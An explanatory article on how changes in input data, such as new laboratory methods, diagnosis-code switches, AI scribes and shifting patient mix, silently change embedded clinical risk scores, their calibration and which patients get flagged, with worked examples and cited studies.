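# How shifts in input data change an embedded clinical risk score and the decisions based on it

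## What an embedded risk score is and how it reaches a clinician

A clinical risk score is a number, calculated from a patient's data, that estimates the chance of an outcome such as death within six months. Medicine has used such scores for decades. Mokhtari-Dizaji's *Forecasting Mortality* gives the example of APACHE, which grades intensive-care patients by their risk of death from measurements that staff collect at admission. Many hospitals now calculate scores with software inside the electronic health record, which retrieves the values automatically and can recalculate the score whenever a new value arrives. Staff therefore don't have to enter the values or look at them, and the score can change for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition.

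In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman is in hospital with heart failure. On Monday evening her estimated risk of dying within six months is 13%. On Tuesday morning it is 17%, above the 15% threshold at which her hospital's software suggests a referral to palliative care (care focused on comfort and on establishing what the patient wants, with or without further treatment of the disease). Overnight the laboratory switched to a new method of measuring albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness, and the new method gives lower readings from the same blood. Her recorded albumin fell from 36 to 32 grams per litre, although the amount in her blood had not changed.

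The physician who opens the patient's chart on Tuesday cannot see that the score rose because the laboratory changed its albumin method. The albumin result has the same name and units as the day before. The laboratory may have printed a new normal range beside it, but the score's formula uses only the number. If the software lists the inputs (the data items the score uses) that raised the score, low albumin will be on the list, just as it would be for a patient who really was getting worse. To catch the error, the physician would need to know when the laboratory changed its method, that albumin is an input, and roughly how much it counts. Otherwise, the physician would have to notice that many other patients' scores rose the same morning, which a single patient's chart does not show.

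### Two senses of "embedded", and how common such scores are

An embedded score is one that software calculates automatically from the patient's record. Clinicians often see the output as a number in the chart, a coloured column in the ward list or an alert. But a score can also be a component of a larger AI tool, which uses it to order a work list, pre-tick a consultation box on an order form, or fill in a line of a patient summary that a language model drafts. The clinician then sees the effect of the score but not the number. For example, the woman with heart failure might appear near the top of a palliative care team's list on Tuesday, and no one would see the 13% and 17% to compare them.

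Surveys give a rough idea of how many hospitals run such software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a data brief from ASTP, the US federal office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated into their records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Use was much more common in hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system (86%) than in independent ones (37%), and among customers of the leading record vendor (90%) than among other hospitals (50%).

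In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 round of the same survey and found that 57% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated into the record, and 69% used predictive AI of any kind, inside or outside the record. The 57% is lower than the federal brief's figure but is poor evidence of a decline, because they counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while the brief excluded those hospitals. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) also excluded them and found that 52.0% of hospitals in 2025 used machine-learning predictive models both inside and outside the record, which is a stricter criterion.

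None of these figures counts mortality scores separately. The federal definition of predictive AI covers any software that classifies people or gives them a risk score, including for the risk of missing an appointment. The closest question in the 2025 survey was about "health trajectories or risks for inpatients", with sepsis and falls as examples, and Richwine and colleagues report that 70% of hospitals used AI for that purpose. They also found that 66% of hospitals had both predictive and generative AI. The survey had no question about whether the output of one feeds the other, so the number of scores that work as hidden components of larger tools is unknown.

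### From the blood sample to the referral

An embedded risk score starts with data recorded to treat, bill or register a patient. A laboratory analyser produces an albumin value, a nurse enters a blood pressure, a coder assigns diagnosis codes after an admission, and a clerk registers an address and a date of birth. Few of the people entering this data know that a score will use it.

The next step is code mapping. Each laboratory has its own names for its tests, so a table in the software links each local name to the one the score uses, often a code from LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests. A similar table groups many separate diagnosis codes into single items such as "heart failure". When a laboratory introduces a new method, it can keep the old code, as it did in the invented case, and the new values then go straight into the score. If it creates a new code instead, the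 score receives no values from the new method until somebody updates the table.

The software then chooses one value for each input, usually the latest result within a time window. If the window is six months and the last albumin result is five months old, the software uses that result. The score then contains a stale value, meaning an old measurement used to represent the patient's current state. If the software finds no result, it may substitute an average or a normal value.

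The calculation itself can be quite simple. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* describes the End of Life Care Index, a score that the record vendor Epic supplies to its customers for all adult patients. It estimates the risk of death within a year by logistic regression, from demographic data, laboratory results, other illnesses and medication. In general form a logistic regression is

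p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is an input, each b is a fixed weight, and p is the estimated risk, which always lies between 0 and 1. The developers find the weights by fitting the formula to past patients whose outcome they know. From then on the weights stay as they are until someone refits the model. There is no term in the formula for how a value was obtained, unless the developers made that an input too. The quality of the outcome data also matters at this stage, since deaths that the developers missed would teach the formula too low a risk. In the case of the Epic index the clinical sites supplied the death data, and it is unclear whether anyone checked them against a national register.

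The software often converts the result into a coarser form before displaying it. The Epic index runs from 0 to 100, with scores up to 14 labelled low risk, 15 to 45 medium, and above 45 high. By the vendor's account, it set the lower boundary so that the medium and high bands together would contain about half of the patients who die within the year, and the upper boundary so that a quarter of the patients in the high band would die in that time. Because every patient in the high band scores above 45 but only a quarter were expected to die, a clinician should not read a score of 60 as a 60% chance of death. Other hospitals rank patients by score and flag a set percentage, such as the top 10%, which keeps the number of flagged patients nearly constant even when the underlying values change. If a hospital instead uses a fixed score as its threshold, like the 15% in the invented case, the number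 of patients above it can rise or fall.

Display rules also affect whether a clinician sees a score. A column in a patient list is visible whenever a clinician opens the list. An alert may fire only when a particular kind of clinician opens the chart or signs an order, and the software may then suppress it for hours or days once someone dismisses it. A patient can therefore cross the threshold without the software notifying anyone, and two hospitals with the same score and threshold can alert clinicians about quite different patients.

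The last step is the action staff take, and its urgency differs a good deal between scores. *Exploring the Utility of the Modified Hospitalized‐Patient One‐Year Mortality Risk Score* (Ghoshal, Prince and colleagues, 2024) examines a one-year mortality score as a trigger for referring hospital inpatients with cancer to palliative care, a step that staff can take over days. An error in this kind of score may lead to a conversation about palliative care that is too early, or to none at all. The National Early Warning Score, in general use in British hospitals, gives points for breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, much like a rapid response call in an American hospital, and staff have only minutes to act.

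### How to tell whether a score is any good

Suppose that before the laboratory's change, the hospital in the invented case checks its score against 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom died within six months. The software flags every patient who scores 15% or above, the high band in this example.

| Band | Patients | Average predicted risk | Died | Survived | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
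| High (flagged) | 200 | 40% | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Middle | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Low | 500 | 2% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 12% | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the software had flagged, here 60 of the 100 who died, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Ward staff notice positive predictive value more directly, because it determines how often an alert is about a patient who will die within the six months.

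Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In the low and middle bands, the two match exactly. In the high band, the score predicts that 40% of patients will die, but 30% do, so it overstates the risk for the patients whose scores prompt a decision.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If patients in the same band count as tied, the patient who died ranks higher in 60,300 pairs and ties in 21,400. Counting each tie as half a point gives 71,000 out of 90,000, or an AUROC of 0.79. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance, and 1 would be a perfect ranking.

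AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's score rose by ten percentage points, AUROC would still be 0.79, although the predictions would be far too high and many more patients would cross the threshold. Developers nevertheless tend to report AUROC first. The vendor of the Epic index reported values of 0.89 to 0.90 at three test sites and 0.86 for cancer patients. The vendor warns in its documentation that the index may be less suitable for cancer patients because records do not reliably hold cancer stage in a form the model can use. These values indicate good ranking, but they do not assure a hospital that a given score means the same risk in its own patients.

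### Three kinds of change in the data, and one that fits none of them

All these measures describe a score on one set of patients at one time. Performance drift is a change over time in how well the score predicts, whatever the cause. A frequent cause is an input shift, a change in the distribution or meaning of the inputs between the data the score was built on and the data it now receives.

Statisticians write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and P(X, Y) for how often each combination occurs. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for finding changes in P(X, Y) and distinguishes three forms of change, each with something held constant.

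In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same. If a hospital opens a ward for the very old, for example, the average age in its data rises, but an 85-year-old with a given set of results has the same risk as before. More patients correctly cross the threshold because more of them are at high risk.

In a prior shift, the outcome rate, P(Y), changes, but the data of patients who die still resemble those of earlier patients who died, and the data of survivors still resemble those of earlier survivors. If deaths among the table's 1,000 patients fall from 100 to 50, the software still flags 60% of those who die, now 30 people, and the same proportion of survivors as before, now about 148. Positive predictive value drops from 30% to about 17%, while sensitivity and AUROC stay the same.

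A concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. For example, after a new heart failure drug comes into use, patients may live longer than those with the same test results did last year. Their predicted risk of death would be the same as last year's, which is now too high.

Real changes often combine these forms. In each case, the software may keep producing scores without any warning, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues call a "silent failure".

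The albumin case does not sit well under any of the three headings. They list changing laboratory testing protocols as an example of covariate shift, and that is correct where a hospital begins to test different patients. It does not fit a new method that gives lower readings, because there the field has come to mean something else. If the new method reads 4 grams per litre lower throughout, a patient at 32 today is as ill as a patient at 36 was last week:

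P_new(Y | X = 32) = P_old(Y | X = 36)

The patients and their chances have not changed, but in the recorded data both P(X) and P(Y|X) have. An analyst who plots albumin by month would see the drop. If she mistook it for a covariate shift, she would wrongly conclude that the hospital was admitting sicker people and that the formula still held for them.

Some changes in what an input means barely affect its distribution. If a clinic stops weighing patients and records the weights they report instead, the distribution of weights will look much as it did before. But the records may no longer show recent weight loss that a few patients haven't noticed, which could be the most useful information that weight provides for a mortality score.

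## Why the data behind a score change

The data behind a score usually change because someone made a reasonable decision for another purpose, as when the laboratory in the invented case adopted a new albumin method. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, sort such causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. They place new treatments under population and setting, but these fit better with habits of care because clinicians introduce them.

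Sorting shifts by cause is practical because different people know about each kind. Laboratory and IT staff know about a new test or code, clinicians and coders know how their habits have changed, and managers know when the hospital has taken over a clinic. These categories of cause do not match the statistical forms of shift, since a new test and a new drug can both change P(Y|X), the risk for given inputs.

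### New diagnosis codes, and a decade of sepsis data from Boston

In October 2015, American hospitals replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10). Such a switch is most likely to fail at the mapping table, which links codes to diseases. If nobody adds the new codes for heart failure, for example, the software doesn't find the condition in newly coded records, and those patients' scores drop. Even a complete table cannot make the two versions equivalent, because they define some diseases differently. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Ellis and others of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, which found that the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories shifted by more than 20% at the switch. A clinician would be unlikely to notice a mapping problem, because the chart shows the name of the disease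 but not the table.

*AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, measured how ten years of changes, including this one, could affect a score. The project, a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the medical news outlet STAT, studied two commercial scores, one from Epic and one from Dascena, for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Neither company makes its model public, so the team built imitations from the published lists of inputs. The results describe these imitations, not the commercial products.

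The data came from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Each model received 24 hours of a patient's data and predicted whether sepsis would begin six hours later. The Dascena imitation used six vital signs and age. The Epic imitation used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders, catheters and diagnosis codes for nine chronic conditions. The team built each model both as a logistic regression and as a recurrent neural network, which is more flexible and processes the hourly values in sequence. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and did not update them. The table gives the AUROC in each period, averaged over three runs.

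| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic-like inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-like inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, Dascena-like inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
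| Logistic regression, Dascena-like inputs | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The AUROC of the neural network with Epic-like inputs ended at 0.525, hardly better than chance, and most of the fall came in the period that contains the code switch. The AUROC of a version retrained without diagnosis codes fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. In networks trained and tested on patients from all years together, including the codes raised AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

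Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of the decline in the models with Epic-like inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network. The logistic regression lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them, so something else must have caused its decline.

Their list of inputs suggests why the network did so badly. The list gives only ICD-10 codes for five of the nine conditions (diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease and chronic kidney disease). If the models used exactly this list, those five inputs were empty for every patient in the training years and started receiving data in October 2015. The team also describes the network as rescaling such inputs according to how much they had varied in training, so an input that had never varied may have been enormously magnified. On this reading, the collapse was largely due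 to a fault in how the codes were mapped, and a hospital whose table covered both versions of the codes would have seen a smaller decline. The study also left out any retraining that a hospital might have done in those ten years.

### Record systems, units, tests and formulas

A new record system can store a measurement differently even when patients' care stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model, studied by Nestor and others, that predicted death in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The model worked with both products after the researchers modified its inputs. Routine updates carry the same risk on a smaller scale, because they can alter the internal definition of a variable. In Britain, a mapping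 error affected patients' scores on QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke.

Yang and colleagues list eight entries in the Boston data that need mapping for diastolic blood pressure alone, depending on the device and the site of measurement. Temperature has six, three in Fahrenheit and three in Celsius. If a ward switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the software merges the entries without converting them, a normal temperature goes from 98.6 to 37. An error that large would probably trip a range check, if the software has one. Many laboratory units differ by a smaller factor, so the wrong number can look like a plausible result from a sick patient. The clinician still sees the correct value and unit on the screen.

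Sometimes the test itself changes. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to Finlayson and colleagues, older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively in patients with a heart attack, whereas the newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in a variety of conditions. Adding 4 grams per litre would correct the albumin input in the invented case, but a troponin input that holds only "positive" or "negative" needs a new cut-off or new weights. Clinicians do see this change, because they have to learn to read the new test. But a doctor who has learned that a faintly positive result often means something other than a heart attack may not realise that the score still treats it like a positive result from the old test.

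A score can also change because the laboratory changes the formula behind one of its inputs. Laboratories estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, the usual American equation also gave Black patients a higher result for the same creatinine. A new version published that year dropped race and adjusted the other terms. For a 78-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the new equation changes estimated kidney function from 43 to 46 millilitres per minute (for a standard body size) if the laboratory had not recorded her as Black, and from 50 to 46 if it had. A mortality score that counts poor kidney function as a risk would therefore fall for some patients and rise for others on the same day, and the hospital's average might hardly move. The new equation has no effect if the score uses creatinine directly or calculates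 its own estimate with the old equation. A physician can check that a patient's creatinine is unchanged, but it is harder to find out whether the score uses the laboratory's estimate or one of these alternatives.

### When live data differ from historical data

The data a score receives can also differ from its training data on the first day of use. Developers usually work with historical records, which are tidier and more complete than live data. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the result arrives at 14:00. A historical table may file that result under 8:00, so a model in development can use it to predict what happens at 10:00, when the live software would not yet have it. Coders add many diagnoses only after discharge, which causes the same problem over days or weeks. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and live data train/serve skew.

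*Performance Degradation between Development and Deployment of a Predictive Model* (2025) describes a severe case at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, where a team developed deep-learning models to predict bloodstream infections in children with a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. The models used many inputs, arranged in eight-hour windows going back as far as 56 days. To run them on current patients, the team built one system to organise the present day's data, another to store earlier data, and software to join the two. The AUROC was 0.97 on historical data, but it stayed below 0.60 through several rounds of repair in the test that was to precede clinical use.

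The team named two main causes besides train/serve skew: feature leakage and overfitting. Feature leakage means that an input gives away the outcome, as an antibiotic order does when the doctor already suspects an infection. Overfitting means that the model learns accidents of its training data that do not recur in new patients. Both inflate the result on historical data, so part of the apparent drop from 0.97 was not a real loss of performance. The team also suspected the model's complexity, poor data governance, too little testing, the difficulty of translating inputs between the historical and live data, too few logs for tracing faults, and a poor handover from the model's developers to the people who installed it.

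The patient's chart would have been little help in finding such a fault, because it would have shown the day's results and the earlier ones in their proper places. The joined version that the model received exists only inside the software, which is why the missing logs mattered.

### Habits of care and documentation

Billing rules can change what a diagnosis code means even when the code stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Gohil and others of the period after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and sepsis on admission 3.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported mortality of these patients fell. Most likely, hospitals had begun to record milder cases, so the code now described a less sick group. The change occurs at the first link, the coder's or doctor's entry. Nobody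 looking at one patient's chart would notice it, since the diagnosis may well be correct.

Staff habits can also alter the outcome a score is meant to predict. In the Boston study, sepsis counted as having started only if staff ordered both antibiotics and a microbiology sample, such as a blood culture, at about the same time. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay. Screening swabs for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to intensive care to 12 hours. Part of the models' remaining decline may therefore come from this shift in recorded onset, and the models may have been no worse at recognising sick patients.

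Death is much harder to redefine, and the team's mortality models held up. Also trained on data from 2008 to 2010, they used vital signs and demographic data from the first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care. By 2017–2019 the neural network's AUROC had gone from 0.745 to 0.777 and the logistic regression's from 0.696 to 0.690. Models that used the same inputs to predict a stay of three days or more got clearly worse, with the neural network falling from 0.661 to 0.564. Length of stay depends partly on when staff choose to discharge or transfer patients. The mortality results don't establish that mortality scores are safe, because these models used no diagnosis codes and the team reported only their AUROC, not their calibration.

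Changes in doctors' ordering habits can change a risk score if the score depends on whether a test was done. If a hospital adds a test to a standard admission order, every new patient gets a test that doctors used to order only when they were worried. Finlayson and colleagues warn that this can raise risk scores artificially. They cite work by Agniel and others in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more informative to a predictive model than the result.

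New treatments can cause a concept shift even when the whole chain of data stays intact. Pate and others, also cited by Finlayson and colleagues, found that predictions of cardiovascular disease in England drifted out of calibration over time, most likely because more people took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A clinician can see that a patient takes a statin but cannot easily tell whether the developers fitted the score's weights to patients who mostly did not.

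### AI note-writing tools and recorded diagnoses

The newest change in documentation comes from AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. They will probably increase the number of recorded diagnoses. Busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions, which a scribe can include without extra typing. Some products also prompt for codes. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge*, retelling a STAT report, cites a chief medical information officer whose software prompts doctors to consider adding a condition that they discussed but did not list. Scribes can also carry old diagnoses into new notes. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes a widely used scribe, Abridge, that draws on the patient's existing diagnoses when it drafts a note. In the health network studied, physicians accepted 80 to 90% of the generated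 text unchanged.

Few sources count diagnoses directly, and their evidence is weak. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) reports that the number of diagnoses per visit that Medicare uses to adjust payments for risk rose 14% at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure taken from the vendor's website. It also cites a 2024 conference abstract from Texas Oncology, in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Dai and colleagues add that such a rise need not be upcoding, which means recording more illness than the patient has, because it often reflects details that doctors used to omit.

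A larger study found the opposite for depression. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 5,000 annual check-ups in Massachusetts that used an AI scribe with similar numbers that did not. The AI-scribed notes were much longer than unscribed ones from the same period (13,629 characters on average against 7,932) and recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but 9% of the AI-scribed visits carried a depression code, against 12% of the unscribed ones. The groups had the same average score on a depression questionnaire, but fewer patients in the AI group had an earlier depression code (17% against 20%), which could explain some of the gap. After adjustment for earlier diagnoses and other differences, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a referral were still 17%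 lower with the AI scribe. When a hospital installs an AI scribe, a risk score based on diagnosis codes could therefore move in the opposite direction from one based on the text of notes.

Most other research concerns billing. Aslim and colleagues found about three more high-complexity visits per physician per month after physicians gained access to the scribe. They attribute the increase to care that physicians actually delivered, but a visit's billing level cannot prove that, and it does not show the number of diagnoses. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* summarises an analysis by American insurers, which found that hospitals added diagnoses to claims without a matching rise in treatment. The analysis concerned AI tools that search finished records for billable conditions. The American Hospital Association replies that patients are older and sicker and that coding has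 become more accurate. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are leading a nationwide study of scribes and coding intensity, a term that can include the number of diagnoses per visit. None of the studies described here tested whether the extra diagnoses changed a mortality score.

The likely effect on a score is still easy to work out. Many mortality scores contain a comorbidity index, which adds points for each recorded illness. In the original Charlson index, heart failure, chronic lung disease and uncomplicated diabetes add one point each, and a cancer that has spread adds six. A patient whose doctor recorded only her heart failure has one point. If the scribe also records her lung disease and diabetes, her score rises to three even though she is no sicker.

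More complete records can make an old score less accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have severe heart failure, which doctors always record, and that 30 of them die within the score's time limit. Another 100 have mild heart failure, which doctors don't record, and 15 of them die. Of the other 800, 40 die. A score built on these records assigns a risk of 30% to patients with a heart failure code and about 6% to those without one (55 deaths among 900). Then a scribe gets the mild cases recorded. The score now assigns 30% to 200 patients and 6% to 800, so it predicts about 109 deaths, although the actual number is still 85. Patients with mild disease have a true risk of 15%, but their predicted risk rises from 6% to 30%. Refitting the score to the new records would lower the weight given to the code, but until then the predictions are worse than they were with incomplete records.

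Uneven use of scribes adds another distortion. Aslim and colleagues found that primary care physicians produced roughly four times as many AI-drafted notes a month as other physicians. If the tool does raise the number of diagnoses, patients who mostly see a primary care doctor would rise in a ranking relative to equally sick patients who mostly see specialists. Gena Lawday, chief quality officer of a Virginia hospital group, warns in *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review) that changing documentation habits can degrade a model without any failure that clinicians would clearly see. She offers no data, but the heart failure example supports her warning because every diagnosis added in it is correct.

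### Changes in the patients

A score can perform worse when the mix of patients changes, even if every measurement and code is correct. A hospital that opens a cancer centre, for example, takes in more of the patients for whom Epic's mortality index may be less suitable. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model by Norgeot and others that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied the data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured people. The difference in patients probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since hospitals also differ in their tests and paperwork.

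Patients can also change their behaviour. After the actress Angelina Jolie spoke publicly about her inherited risk of breast cancer, many more women referred themselves for genetic testing. A visit to a specialist clinic then no longer indicated the same risk as when doctors sent only the patients who worried them. Clinicians would notice this kind of change sooner than a new code or a faulty mapping because they meet the patients, but to connect it to the score they would have to know that the score counts clinic visits.

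An epidemic can bring patients unlike any in the data the score was built on. Finlayson and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the amount of influenza in the United States. It relied heavily on the usual winter pattern and completely missed the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which did not follow the seasons. A clinical mortality score has a similar problem with a new disease, as hospitals found during the COVID-19 pandemic. The formula weights an abnormal result as it did for older illnesses, but the new disease may be more or less deadly at the same values. Staff know that there is an epidemic, but in its first weeks they have too few outcomes to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

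Mergers can bring all these causes at once. The clinicians whom Yang and colleagues interviewed thought that acquisitions and partnerships had changed the mix of patients in Boston, and that this had changed how often staff took microbiology samples. The study did not test that explanation. An acquired hospital also brings its own laboratory, test names and coders. Doctors on the wards would soon notice older or poorer patients arriving from the new site, but would be much less likely to learn that its laboratory measures albumin by another method.

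## How a changed input alters the score and who is flagged

In a logistic score, the effect of a wrong input is easy to calculate. If z stands for the weighted sum of the inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If an input reads too high by some amount, z changes by that amount times the input's weight, whatever the patient's other values are.

A hypothetical patient is at a hospital that flags everyone with a risk of 10% or more. Her inputs add up to z = −2.40, which gives a risk of 8.3%. The laboratory then introduces a test that reads 50 units higher on the same blood, and the score's weight for this test is 0.3 per 50 units. Her z becomes −2.10 and her risk 10.9%, so the software flags her.

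The same 0.3 raises the predicted risk by more percentage points for some patients than for others. It multiplies the odds (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A predicted risk of 1% rises to 1.3%, and a risk of 50% rises to 57%.

An error in a yes/no input, such as a diagnosis code, changes z by the input's full weight. Suppose heart failure has a weight of 0.7 and an incomplete mapping table drops the code. The calculated risk for a patient with heart failure could then fall from 12% to 6.3%, and the software would stop flagging him.

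### A fixed threshold

The new test affects everyone whose blood the laboratory analyses. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the z values of the hospital's patients follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the score was perfectly calibrated with the old test. The new test moves the whole curve up by 0.3, while the 10% threshold stays at z = −2.20. The table shows the results, calculated before rounding.

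| Per 1,000 patients | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Patients who die | 45 | 45 |
| Flagged patients | 96 | 158 |
| Flagged patients who die | 15 | 21 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 34% | 46% |

The score now predicts 58 deaths where 45 occur, so its calibration is worse. AUROC does not change because the patients' ranking stays the same. Sensitivity rises, but the score has not improved, since the hospital could have flagged the same 158 patients with the old test by lowering the score's threshold to 7.6%.

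Flagging 62 more patients can do harm if staff have no time to check them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates sepsis alerts with a physician assistant who can check only a limited number of patients per shift. In the basic version, the assistant chooses at random among the patients for whom staff request a check. If the hospital in the example chose this way and had time for 96 patients, then with the old test it would reach all 15 flagged patients who die. With the new test it would reach only 12 or 13 of the flagged patients who die, because lower-risk patients would take some of the places. In the simulation, fixed thresholds did up to 50% worse than the best threshold when capacity was low, even if the assistant saw patients in order of priority. The simulation did not include an input shift, which would change the number of alerts without anyone deciding to change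 it.

A new test rarely differs from the old one by the same amount in every sample. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated 432 combinations of old and new measurements in logistic models. When the new measurement differed by a constant, for example after a switch to another manufacturer's glucose monitor, the models overestimated risk and AUROC did not appear to change, as in the invented example.

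Random error had a different effect. In a model with a single input, a less precise new measurement lowered the average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.655 and made the predictions too extreme. A more precise one raised AUROC from 0.655 to 0.745 but left the predictions too close to the average, because a model fitted to imprecise values gives them a weight that is too small once the values become more reliable. A hospital that buys a better analyser could therefore rank its patients better but get less accurate probabilities. The effects were smaller when the model had a second, unchanged input, and most mortality scores have many inputs.

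### A percentile cut-off

A hospital can keep the number of flagged patients steady by using a percentile cut-off. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, a US Veterans Health Administration score that converts logistic probabilities into ranks from 0 to 99.

If the hospital in the example flags the top 10% of its patients, the patient at the cut-off has a predicted risk of 9.8% with the old test. Switching all patients to the new test raises that figure to 12.8%. The software still flags the same people, so the change misleads only those who read the probabilities themselves.

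The result is different if only half of the clinics switch. For example, one ranking might include 5,000 patients at clinics with the new test and 5,000 equally sick patients at clinics with the old one. Before the switch, the software flags about 500 patients in each group. Afterwards, it flags about 630 (12.6%) at the new-test clinics and 370 (7.4%) at the others. The total is still 1,000, or 10%, so a report that gives only the total would look normal.

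About 130 people are no longer flagged, although neither their health nor their own clinic's test has changed. The cut-off is now a predicted risk of 11.4%, and a patient with a true risk of 9% at a new-test clinic is flagged while one with a true risk of 11% at an old-test clinic is not. Recalibrating all 10,000 scores together would not change who is flagged, because patients would stay in the same order. Fixing this would require correcting the new-test clinics' scores separately.

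### Creatinine tests and the liver transplant list

A liver transplant list is a real ranking of this kind, since it contains patients whose blood different laboratories have tested. Many countries give priority to patients with a high MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the short-term risk of death. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the original formula:

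MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that accumulates when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Because the formula uses logarithms, a creatinine reading that is 10% too high adds about 0.9 points anywhere between the formula's limits. The formula counts values below 1 as 1 and creatinine above 4 as 4, so an error entirely outside these limits has no effect. After the score is rounded to a whole number, most patients with this error gain one point and a few gain none.

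Laboratories measure creatinine mainly with the Jaffe method or the enzymatic method. The Jaffe method relies on a colour reaction that the colour of bilirubin can disturb, while the enzymatic method is less sensitive to bilirubin. *Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* compared both methods on the same samples. The MELD scores calculated from the results differed by at most 4 points, in a patient who scored 31 with the enzymatic method and 35 with the Jaffe method.

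The most recent measurements are from Kaya, Quast and colleagues (2026), in *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation*. They prepared 396 mixtures with known amounts of creatinine and bilirubin, derived a correction for each method, and checked the corrections on 32 patient samples with a more exact reference method. The Jaffe method overestimated creatinine by about 7% plus a constant 0.06 milligrams per decilitre. They corrected the creatinine values behind 20,359 scores from patients with advanced liver disease and 251,637 scores from an American transplant registry. The original MELD score changed in 8.8% of the first group and 12.1% of the second, by no more than two points. According to the article's text, nearly all the changes were decreases. One figure caption reports mostly increases for the registry, but the survival tables match the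 text.

A difference of one or two points can decide which of two otherwise similar patients comes first on the list. Kaya and colleagues report that more than 60% of laboratories in German and American quality programmes still use the Jaffe method, so the lists mix patients tested by the two methods, much like the clinics in the invented example.

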